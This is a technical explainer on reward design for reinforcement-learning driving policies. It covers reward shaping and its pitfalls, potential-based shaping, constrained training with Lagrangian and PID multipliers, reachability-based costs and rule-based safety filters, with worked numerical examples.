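In the best-known example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the program received a reward for moving towards the goal, it learned to ride in circles, because it gained points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the half that led away. Each lap of a circle 20 metres across earns as much as 20 metres of real progress, and the rider can repeat it indefinitely. A car given the same reward could learn to keep circling a roundabout.

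Hints like this are common in driving research. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 used shaping rewards and another two arguably did. Four papers penalized straying from the centre of the lane. Others penalized changing lane, steering in any direction but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking. Standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes rather than the behaviour they expect to produce them.

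Knox's team studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping. Only three reported the return, so readers of the other five can't easily tell whether a car drove badly because training was incomplete or because the reward favoured bad driving.

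In one of the two papers that acknowledged shaping, a study of a racing game, Jaritz and colleagues also described the harm shaping did. Their reward falls as the car moves away from the middle of the track, although the fastest line through a bend cuts across the middle. They reported that "the car will always try to remain in the track center" and gave this as one reason for its imperfect driving.

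On a public road, the same hint can be dangerous. One of the town-driving rewards in the survey gives the car up to 1 point per step for driving at the desired speed and subtracts 0.25 for each metre between the car and a precomputed path. Suppose the path follows the lane centre and a cyclist is riding near the edge. If the car moves out by a metre for three seconds, it loses 7.5 points, or about 6.5 after applying the training discount factor of 0.99. If it hits the cyclist, the drive ends and it loses 1 point plus future rewards with a discounted value of about 100. Staying in the centre therefore has the higher expected return unless the chance of hitting the cyclist is above 6 per cent.

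Even a tiny penalty for changing lanes can do harm. Another surveyed reward gives the car 1 point per two-second step, minus the fraction by which it misses its desired speed, and minus 0.01 for a lane change. The penalty hardly discourages overtaking, because following the lorry at 25 m/s instead of 33.3 m/s loses 0.25 points a step. But the reward has no term for collisions or for distance from other road users, so the 0.01 penalty is enough to stop the car from moving over to give a pedestrian or an erratic driver more room.

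Hints can also interact. The reward with an overtaking bonus gives 0.5 points for passing a vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. The bonus and penalties cancel if the car pulls out, passes and pulls back in, but the car keeps 0.25 points if it stays in the overtaking lane.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer writes a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, with higher numbers for more promising ones. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the shaping reward

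F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Their theorem states that adding F to the true reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. Over three steps, with Φ₀ as the potential at the start and Φ₃ as the potential at the end, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

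Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the same happens over a drive of any length N, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The car can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of all policies, including the bad ones, stays the same.

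For the bicycle, a suitable potential is minus the distance to the goal. Moving away from the goal then loses the rider whatever it gained by approaching, so circling gains nothing. For the lane-centring hint, the potential could be minus the distance from the centre. The car loses a point when it moves out a metre to pass the cyclist and recovers it when it moves back, so giving the cyclist room has no lasting effect on the return.

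Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other form of shaping offers this guarantee without assumptions about the true reward or how the environment behaves. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show why.

The guarantee extends to simulators in which several cars learn at once. Grześ cites proofs by two research groups that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no car can do better by changing only its own policy.

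### What happens when the drive ends

The proof depends on the potential of the final state. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending is worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, as practically every discount factor in use is.

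The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a drive stops. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ suggested in earlier work, does not work because the same difference in potential can arise one step before the end.

Suppose a car gains 10 points for arriving, loses 20 for crashing and receives nothing for staying parked. The designer uses the percentage of the route completed as the potential, with no discounting. If the potential isn't reset to zero when the episode ends, a car that crashes halfway has a return of −20 + 50 = 30, which is better than staying parked. With the reset, the car loses those 50 points when it crashes, so its return is −20. CaRL's progress reward works like this potential without the reset, so it is part of the true reward and gives the car credit for an unfinished trip.

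A time limit also ends a drive, and Grześ requires the potential to be zero there, as do Müller and Kudenko. But if the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards the car would have received after the cut-off, the sum of rewards continues beyond the time limit, and the potential should keep its usual value.

Even a constant reward can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c points to every step is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For a time penalty of 0.1 points a step and γ = 0.99, that potential is 10. To keep the penalty from changing the best policy, the designer would have to subtract 10 points at the last step of every drive instead of the usual 0.1. This is the discounted total the car would have lost if the penalties had continued forever, so the car could not reduce its total penalty by ending the drive early, whether by crashing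 or by arriving. A designer who wants the car to save time should put the time penalty in the true reward and deal with the incentive to crash by other means.

### Five minutes of tailgating

The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping unsuitable for some safety penalties. Suppose the designer wants the car to stay at least two seconds behind the lorry and chooses the potential

Φ = −5(2 − h) when the headway h is below 2 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

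At a headway of 0.4 seconds, the potential is −8. Without discounting, the car loses 8 points as it closes in, loses nothing while it holds the gap, and regains them when it drops back. The total is therefore zero whether it tailgates for five seconds or five minutes. A fixed penalty of 0.1 points per step, at ten steps a second, would subtract 5 points for five seconds and 300 for five minutes.

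With discounting at γ = 0.99, a car that holds a headway of 0.4 seconds receives 0.99 × (−8) + 8 = 0.08 points at every step. These small gains make up for the delay before the car recovers its 8 points, so the discounted total is still zero. However, the plain sum of the gains is 4 points after five seconds of tailgating and 240 after five minutes. An engineer who monitors the plain sum of all rewards during training could mistake the tailgating for an improvement, which is a practical reason to record the true return separately.

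The reward published with the CARLA simulator has a similar flaw. According to the formula listed by Knox and colleagues, the car loses twice the change in the share of its body that overlaps the oncoming lane, so it loses 2 points when it crosses over completely and gains 2 when it returns. The formula uses plain differences without γ, so under discounting the 2 points gained on return are worth less the longer the car stays on the wrong side, but the total loss never exceeds 2 points. The car gains 1 point for each metre of progress, so two metres of progress make up for that loss even if the car drives a kilometre on the wrong side. The reward treats overlap with the pavement in the same way.

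Another reward in the survey errs in the opposite direction. It subtracts 100 points for every tenth of a second the car spends in the oncoming lane and 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. A car that swerves into an empty oncoming lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian loses 1,000 points, ten times the collision penalty. However, a collision also ends the drive, so the car earns no further reward for speed.

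### Is a short gap a hint or a harm?

If tailgating is wrong in itself, its penalty belongs in the true reward and should grow with the time spent tailgating. If a short gap matters only because it helps the algorithm anticipate crashes, the penalty is shaping and should leave the best policy unchanged.

Knox and colleagues use a fuel penalty to show why the distinction matters. The penalty discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But people want to avoid both fuel use and crashes, so with correct weights the car accepts more of one only when the reduction in the other is worth more. Nobody values a shaping reward in itself, so the drive gets worse when the car gives up safety or progress to collect more of it.

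One way to classify a penalty is to compare two trips with the same duration, the same comfort and no crash. The car follows a lorry at two seconds on the first trip and at 0.4 seconds on the second. A designer who thinks the trips are equally good should treat the headway penalty as shaping. Most people would probably prefer the first trip, because the second exposed the lorry driver to a danger that happened not to cause an accident.

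In steady simulated traffic, the lorries may never brake hard, and the headway penalty is then the only term that reflects the risk of tailgating. If they brake as often and as hard as real lorries, tailgating leads to crashes at a realistic rate. The collision penalty then already covers the risk, and the headway penalty counts it twice.

A designer can calculate a penalty for this purpose. The expected loss of life in a crash was estimated earlier at $71,000. Suppose a car following at 0.4 seconds would crash once every 100 hours because the lorry brakes hard. Each second of tailgating then carries an expected loss of about 20 cents, so five seconds costs $1 and five minutes $59. The 100-hour figure is only an illustration, and a real one would have to come from traffic data. Replacing rare, large penalties with small, regular ones also makes the return less variable and so easier to learn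 from. If the simulator already produces some of these crashes, the designer should deduct them from the calculated rate.

The case for treating TTC penalties as shaping is stronger, because of the false alarms described earlier. When the car brakes gently for a stationary queue, a per-step penalty teaches it to approach more slowly than necessary. With a potential of −1/TTC, the car loses points as TTC falls and regains them as it brakes to a stop, so the false alarm has no lasting effect. But a very low TTC can frighten a pedestrian even if the car stops in time. A designer who counts that fear as a harm needs a separate penalty for it in the true reward.

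Whether a reward counts as shaping can also depend on traffic law. One reward in the survey encourages the car to keep to the right when no other vehicle is in the way. Knox and colleagues decline to classify it because some US states require drivers to keep right except when passing and others do not. The same formula is therefore part of the true reward in some states and a shaping reward in others.

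### Whether potentials speed up learning

The theorem doesn't cover how quickly the algorithm finds the best policy. Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the return if the car takes that action now. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values and training on the true reward alone. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which situations are good, which the algorithm gradually replaces with what it learns from experience.

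In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the return and the baseline it is compared with. If the baseline is accurate, the difference between them stays the same, so shaping can help only while the baseline estimates are still poor.

Even a perfect potential may not help unless the size of its hints suits the program's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the program had to move from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward only at the goal. The potential of each square was the highest return achievable from it. When all the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the program still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. Starting them 0.01 away from zero solved this problem.

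Discounting can also give the shaping reward the wrong sign when the potential changes only slightly. With the headway potential above, a car travelling at 25 m/s with a headway of one second has a potential of −5. If it closes in on the lorry at 2 m/s, the potential falls by 0.04 per step, yet the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−5.04) + 5, or about +0.01. The reward is positive at any closing speed below about 2.5 m/s. Shaping rewards over the whole manoeuvre offset this gain, but early in training the positive reward encourages the car to close in. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.25 m/s.

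The last step of a drive needs similar care. Just before the car hits the lorry, its headway is almost zero and its potential is close to −10. Resetting the potential to zero at the end adds 10 points, so with a collision penalty of 5 the crash step has a reward of +5. The car lost those 10 points on the way in, but an algorithm that updates its estimates one step at a time may at first treat the crash as a good outcome. The collision penalty should therefore be larger in magnitude than the lowest potential. With the potential based on route completion, the reset subtracts points at the destination. A car that gains 10 points for arriving but loses 100 to the reset has a final reward of −90, so the designer should keep that potential below the arrival reward.

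Müller and Kudenko propose correcting mismatches with the initial estimates by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end. They warn that this can make every ending look good or every ending look bad, which matters most when runs are short or the type of ending is important. Both conditions apply to driving, where training runs are often short and arriving is very different from crashing.

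Experiments with the method used grids and two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, so they are weak evidence about traffic. The driving comparisons described earlier, between CaRL and Roach and between the RSS-based reward and its baselines, don't isolate the effect of shaping, because each changed several parts of the reward at once. A researcher could isolate it by training one policy on the true reward alone, a second with an added per-step headway penalty and a third with the same hint written as a potential. Comparing their true returns and collision rates at several points in training would show whether the hint speeds up learning and whether it changes how the trained policy drives.

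## Limiting unsafe behaviour with constraints during training

A constraint lets the designer set an acceptable amount of unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm searches for the penalty needed to stay within it. If the designer sets the penalty instead, they find out only after training how much unsafe behaviour remains. Constrained training also measures unsafe behaviour separately from the reward, so a car can't make up for breaking the limit by driving further or faster.

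### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probabilities of what happens next and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, use this form for motorway driving. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return R(π) among those that keep the expected cost within the limit:

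C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

The cost can have its own discount factor, which changes what a limit on the total means. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds the car spends within 25 metres of the vehicle ahead, so each 0.1-second step in that zone adds 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total can never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 seconds, even if the car tailgates for the whole trip. Eight seconds of tailgating that begin a minute into the drive add only about 0.01 seconds to the total. To limit tailgating to eight seconds per trip, a designer should therefore compare the limit with the undiscounted sum of the costs, as the example below does.

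### Two policies and a limit

Suppose an engineer has two policies for the motorway trip, and the limit on average time in the 25-metre zone is 8 seconds per trip. Policy A closes up behind lorries before overtaking. It has a return of 90 and averages 12 seconds in the zone. Policy B stays further back, with a return of 70 and an average of 5 seconds.

If the designer uses a penalty of w points per second instead of a limit, A scores 90 − 12w and B scores 70 − 5w. The scores are equal at w = 20/7, or about 2.86. At w = 2.8, the algorithm picks A, which is 4 seconds over the limit. At w = 2.9, it picks B, which is 3 seconds under the limit and earns less return than the limit would have allowed.

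The car can do better by choosing between A and B at random at the start of each trip. If it uses A on a share p of trips, its average cost is 12p + 5(1 − p), which equals 8 when p = 3/7. Its average return is then 78.6, the highest possible within the limit. No fixed weight singles out this policy. At a weight of 20/7, A, B and every mixture of them score 55.7, so maximising the score does not favour this mixture over the others.

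Now add a third policy with a return of 75 and a cost of 8. It is the best single policy within the limit, so a designer who doesn't want to choose at random would pick it. But A scores higher than this policy at any weight below 3.75, and B scores higher at any weight above 1.67, so no penalty weight selects it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, prove the same point with the problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising a weighted sum of the two functions always puts x at one end of the range instead, where it either breaks the limit or stays far inside it with cos x at its maximum.

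### The Lagrangian

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to put the return and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ enforces the limit when it is chosen, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy with the highest L under this worst-case λ is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

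Algorithms work in the opposite order, first finding the best policy for a given λ and then looking for the λ at which the best policy's L is lowest. In the example, the best L is 82 at both λ = 2 (policy A) and λ = 4 (policy B). Its minimum is 78.6, at λ = 20/7, which equals the return of the best mixture. The right multiplier is thus the break-even penalty weight. It is also the amount by which the best return would rise if the limit allowed one more second of tailgating, about 2.86 points.

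For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the algorithm does ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as the special case in which the multiplier stays at its starting value.

### One round of training

A round of training has four steps:

1. The car drives a batch of simulated trips with the current policy.
2. The algorithm averages the returns and costs of those trips to estimate R and C.
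3. It adjusts the policy to increase R − λC.
4. It sets the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, adds these steps to PPO. The table shows these steps for policies A and B, with η = 0.2. For simplicity, the example assumes that the algorithm switches immediately to the better policy in each round.

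| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | B | 5 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 7 | 3.4 | B | 5 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 2.8 | A | 12 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 3.6 | B | 5 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | B | 5 | −0.6 |
| 11 | 2.4 | A | 12 | +0.8 |

Round 12 starts at 3.2 again, and the sequence from round 5 repeats. The algorithm uses A in three rounds out of seven, so the average cost over the cycle is 8 and the average return is 78.6, which matches the theory. But no single round has a policy with a cost of 8. If the engineer stops training after round 6, the car tailgates for 12 seconds a trip, compared with 5 seconds after round 7. A neural network changes more gradually than this and may settle near the limit, but the engineer still has to measure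 the cost of the final policy, since the average over training can meet the limit even when the final policy exceeds it.

### Violations and oscillation

The first four rounds all exceed the limit because the multiplier starts at zero and takes time to grow. With a step size of 0.02, the first 36 would. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but they rule the method out for a car that learns on public roads. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) compares algorithms on a task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal without entering hazards. PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained algorithms all took unsafe actions during training. The paper's own method took none, but it relied on dividing the arena into a 50-by-50 grid, which would be hard to do for traffic.

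The switching between A and B is a simple case of a well-known problem. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the ordinary multiplier to an integral controller, which responds to the running total of past errors. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and it stays high for a while after the cost drops below the limit. As a result, the policy alternates between too little caution and too much.

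Their remedy adds one term for the current excess and another for the trend, making the multiplier a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller like those that regulate temperature or speed. If the cost drops from 12 to 5 and the current-excess term has a weight of 0.2, that term alone immediately lowers the multiplier by 1.4.

The evidence for PID control is mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test tasks for simulated robots, reports that every constrained algorithm met its average limit on tasks with a speed limit. Costs swung widely on navigation tasks with more randomness, but PID control reduced the swings. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that PID control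 often does no better in practice, according to a 2026 paper on multipliers by Zhang and colleagues, discussed below. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. This reduced oscillation in simulation, but its use on real machines is left to future work.

Traffic resembles the random navigation tasks more than the speed-limit ones, so designers of driving policies should expect some oscillation. They can plot the multiplier during training, save policies at intervals, and keep only those that stay within the cost limit in a separate test.

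### What an average leaves out

A policy whose average meets the limit exactly can still be dangerous on some trips. The best mixture of A and B tailgates for more than 8 seconds on three trips out of seven. A policy that tailgates for 800 seconds on one trip in 100 and never on the others also averages 8 seconds per trip.

Tests of *Saute RL* show how large this gap can be. A simulated robot car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and the researchers recorded its costs per episode during training:

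| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier produced a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier but a higher cost in the worst 1 per cent of episodes. The fourth method uses conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes. It removed most of the bad episodes but left a few with very high costs. *Saute RL* adds the remaining cost budget to the policy's inputs, so the car can become more careful as it uses up the budget. These results come from a small robot arena, but a low average can also hide bad episodes for a car whose crashes are concentrated at one kind of junction.

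### Costs that are almost always zero

The average is a particularly poor guide when the limit is close to zero. With a limit of one crash in 50,000 trips and batches of 1,000 trips, a policy exactly at the limit has no crashes in 98 per cent of batches, and the multiplier falls slightly after each of these. A batch with one crash has 50 times the permitted crash rate and raises the multiplier by as much as 49 crash-free batches lower it, so the multiplier depends mostly on chance. The crash-free batches also contain no examples of what causes a crash, so constrained training has the same difficulty with rare events as training with very large penalties.

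A cost limit of zero creates another problem because the measured cost is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Every early crash permanently raises the penalty for later ones, and the car may end up not moving. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a multiplier that keeps growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint, which at least gives the engineer a warning.

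A designer can avoid much of this by measuring something more frequent than crashes. Fischer and colleagues use a safety index, a number that is positive when the car is in danger:

φ = (σ + D_min)ⁿ − Dⁿ − kḊ.

Here D is the distance to another vehicle, Ḋ is the rate at which that distance changes, D_min is the minimum distance, and σ, n and k are adjustable. For example, with σ = 5, D_min = 20, n = 1 and k = 2, a car 40 metres behind the lorry at the same speed has a φ of −15, so it is safe. If the car is closing in at 8.3 m/s, φ is 1.6, which is unsafe. If it stays 10 metres behind at the lorry's speed, φ is 15, so the index also detects steady tailgating, which time to collision does not.

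The car incurs a cost when it passes from safety into danger, or when it is already in danger and φ doesn't fall by at least a set amount in one step. A tailgating car therefore incurs a cost at every step unless it drops back fast enough. The cost can't go below −0.1, so that the car doesn't learn to stay as far as possible from everyone else.

### A multiplier for every situation

A stricter kind of constraint requires h(x) ≤ 0 in every situation x that the car enters, where h is a function that is positive in unsafe situations. A single multiplier is poorly suited to this constraint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that it gives the constraint the same weight in every situation, which tends to make a policy too cautious where there is little danger and too bold where there is a lot.

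The alternative is to use a separate multiplier for each situation. There are infinitely many situations, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the situation. In Fischer and colleagues' motorway study, a multiplier of zero means the car is safe, a moderate value means it is on the edge of what is safe, and a value above a set threshold means it can no longer satisfy the constraint.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. In its test on the MetaDrive driving simulator, the results depended heavily on the network's learning rate. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the oscillation. First, a network generalises between similar inputs, so raising the multiplier for a car 5 metres behind a lorry can also raise it for one at a safe distance. Second, once the policy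 has learned to keep away from a hazard, the training data contain few examples of it, so later updates can erase the multiplier that kept the car away.

Their method, ALaM, changes both the policy update and the multiplier update. The policy objective gains a penalty proportional to the square of the excess, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. For the multiplier, the algorithm calculates a target value for each situation and trains the network to match it:

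λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − 0.1)).

F(x) is the expected number of unsafe steps after situation x, with later steps discounted. The weight ρ grows by 1 per cent whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. If λ is 2 and ρ is 5, the target is 3.5 when F(x) is 0.4 and 1.6 when F(x) is 0.02.

The 0.1 in the formula is a tolerance that Zhang and colleagues added to prevent overly cautious policies. Without it, the target could never be lower than the current multiplier, because F is never negative. But the tolerance weakens the promise that every step will be safe, allowing, for example, a 10 per cent chance of one unsafe step in the immediate future. The limit still applies to an average, taken over everything that might follow a given situation rather than over all trips.

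On eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, with five training runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. The ordinary multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly, while PID control was steadier but often had a lower return. In one navigation task, ALaM's multipliers around an obstacle increased with the robot's speed, as they should, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The earlier network rated almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

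The tasks involve simple vehicles and simulated animals, with no traffic. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge, but the proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex. Neural network policies generally don't satisfy these assumptions. The method is promising for driving, but nobody can infer a crash rate on the road from these results.

### Costs that act before a crash is unavoidable

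A constraint on contact comes too late in many emergencies. A car travelling at 33.3 m/s, 60 metres from a stationary queue, needs 69 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². Unless it can steer round the queue, a crash is already certain, even though the car has not touched anything yet.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for identifying such situations. It gives each situation x a value V(x), the worst level of h that the car will encounter within a set time if it reacts as well as possible to the worst possible disturbances. The calculation works backwards from one step to the one before:

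V(x) = max{h(x), the lowest V(x′) the car can guarantee at the next step}.

A positive V means that the car is in danger now or can no longer be guaranteed to avoid it. Calculating V exactly requires a grid over all the variables, which is impractical for a realistic vehicle model.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, therefore learn V from recordings of five professional drivers, who made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle. About 35 per cent of the resulting trajectories counted as collisions. Their h covers skidding as well as contact, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still make the car lose control. The cost is zero when V is zero or negative, and rises in proportion to V above that, up to a maximum of 1. A PID multiplier keeps the discounted total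 cost within a limit of 1.

They trained the policy in simulation to steer round an obstacle at 40 metres on a slippery road and return to its lane by 80 metres. To find out what each part contributed, they replaced V with the current value of h in one comparison and the PID multiplier with an ordinary multiplier in another.

| Cost and multiplier | No collision | Reached the goal | Highest V |
|---|---|---|---|
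| Reachability, PID | 100% | 100% | −0.019 |
| Current danger only, PID | 100% | 70% | −0.001 |
| Reachability, ordinary | 100% | 90% | −0.017 |

None of the three policies hit the obstacle, so the experiment gives no evidence that the reachability cost prevents more collisions. It does suggest that acting early helps the car finish the manoeuvre without leaving the road or turning too far. The experiment used only ten random seeds and one obstacle position, and a policy with no collisions in ten runs could still have a true collision rate of about one in four. The last column also favours the two policies trained on V, because it uses that same learned function as its test.

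Jiang and colleagues also tried the policy on a real car on a slippery test site, at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control switched off. They report that the car slid sideways at no more than 0.67 m/s with the policy, compared with 1.24 m/s with a conventional planner and controller. They leave moving obstacles and other traffic for future work.

### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

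Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. A smooth ride, low fuel use and a central position in the lane are preferences, because people will trade a little of each for something else and there is no obvious threshold. A speed limit is a requirement, and so is a maximum time at a short headway if the designer or a regulator is prepared to set one. Setting a threshold where none exists can do harm, since a limit of 8 seconds makes 7.9 seconds fully acceptable and 8.1 a failure.

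Their main practical argument for constraints is that penalties are hard to tune, because a penalty weight has no meaning on its own and changing it has unpredictable effects. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for a multiplier. The constrained classifier was 84 per cent accurate at the target, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest penalised one that met the requirement. Each constrained run took about 5 per cent longer to train. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight, so the experiment shows that penalties are harder to tune, but not whether a well-tuned one does worse. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes this idea further in robotics by building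 whole tasks out of constraints, so that the algorithm sets all the weights.

A well-tuned penalty can arguably do as well as a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes an existing penalty method that is equivalent to the constrained problem if the weight is larger than the largest multiplier, although the method doesn't specify a suitable range for the weight. In the two-policy example, suppose the designer penalises only the amount by which the average cost exceeds 8 seconds. Any weight above 20/7 then makes the 3/7 mixture the best choice, with a return of 78.6. But this penalty depends on an average over many trips, so the designer can't write it as an ordinary reward for each step.

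The shape of the penalty also matters. If the designer squares the excess, the best mixture has a cost of 9.4 seconds with a weight of 1 and 8.1 seconds with a weight of 10, and the cost stays above 8 seconds however large the weight is. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constraint only as the weight approaches infinity. Large weights also make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

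The objection that no fixed weight can find the right policy is weaker in reinforcement learning than in the classifier example, because a car can choose between policies at random. With such mixing, every best trade-off between return and cost is optimal for some fixed weight, though other policies may tie with it. Constrained training also needs tuning, including a step size for the multiplier and often settings to damp its swings. A bad penalty weight changes the problem the algorithm solves, while a bad step size makes it solve the intended problem poorly. If a designer can run training many times and checks the cost of each policy, the two approaches may produce similar policies.

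Crashes fit neither approach well. They are unacceptable, which suggests a constraint, but they are too rare for a multiplier to be adjusted reliably. A reasonable compromise is to keep a crash penalty in the reward and constrain a more frequent warning sign. Jiang and colleagues do this, using fixed penalties for collisions and for leaving the road alongside the reachability cost. Neither method guarantees safety once the car meets traffic unlike the simulator's. A safety filter is used to prevent particular unsafe actions in those conditions.

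Constraints have a clearer advantage when someone other than the engineer sets the standard. A regulator or a manufacturer's safety team can debate a limit of "8 seconds per trip" and test whether a car complies, but they would struggle to debate a penalty of "2.86 points per second". An engineer could also lower that penalty during routine tuning without anyone noticing that the car had become less safe. Setting the limit still involves judging how much progress to give up, so whoever sets it should see the effect on both cost and reward. On the speed-limit tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98 per cent compared with plain PPO, but it also reduced the reward by 45 per cent.

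They should also specify which trips count toward the average. If half of those trips are on empty roads, the car can spend 16 seconds too close to other vehicles on every trip in traffic and still meet a limit of 8 seconds.

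## Blocking unsafe actions while the car drives

A trained policy can still choose an unsafe action on the road despite penalties and constraints, so designers may add a safety filter to check each action.

### The case for rules outside the learner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that hard safety rules belong outside the learned part of the system, because the penalties needed to make accidents very rare also make returns too variable to learn from. A second argument for keeping the rules separate is that learned caution may not carry over to new roads. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) trained policies on a simulated roundabout or intersection. With their best safety reward, the policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the training map and 0.59 on the other.

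In the 2016 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a learned policy chooses driving goals, which the paper calls "Desires". These are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of). A planner that is not learned then looks for a trajectory of ten positions, 0.1 seconds apart, that fits these goals.

The planner penalises each trajectory for departing from the goals. For example, a car giving way should reach the crossing point of the two paths at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. Arriving only 0.2 seconds after it incurs a penalty of 0.3, before weighting. Hard constraints rule out any trajectory that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The planner can therefore reject an unsafe decision by the policy to go ahead of a fast vehicle, provided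 it has predicted that vehicle's path correctly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the design on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from two sides and some from each side have to cross to the other. Six nearby vehicles can be labelled in 3⁶ = 729 ways, so the policy makes a series of smaller choices. It decides whether to change lane; then whether to go, push towards the lane marking or stay; then whether to change speed; and finally how to label each vehicle. The policy first imitated human drivers, then trained in a simulator where two groups of cars took turns learning against each other for ten rounds.

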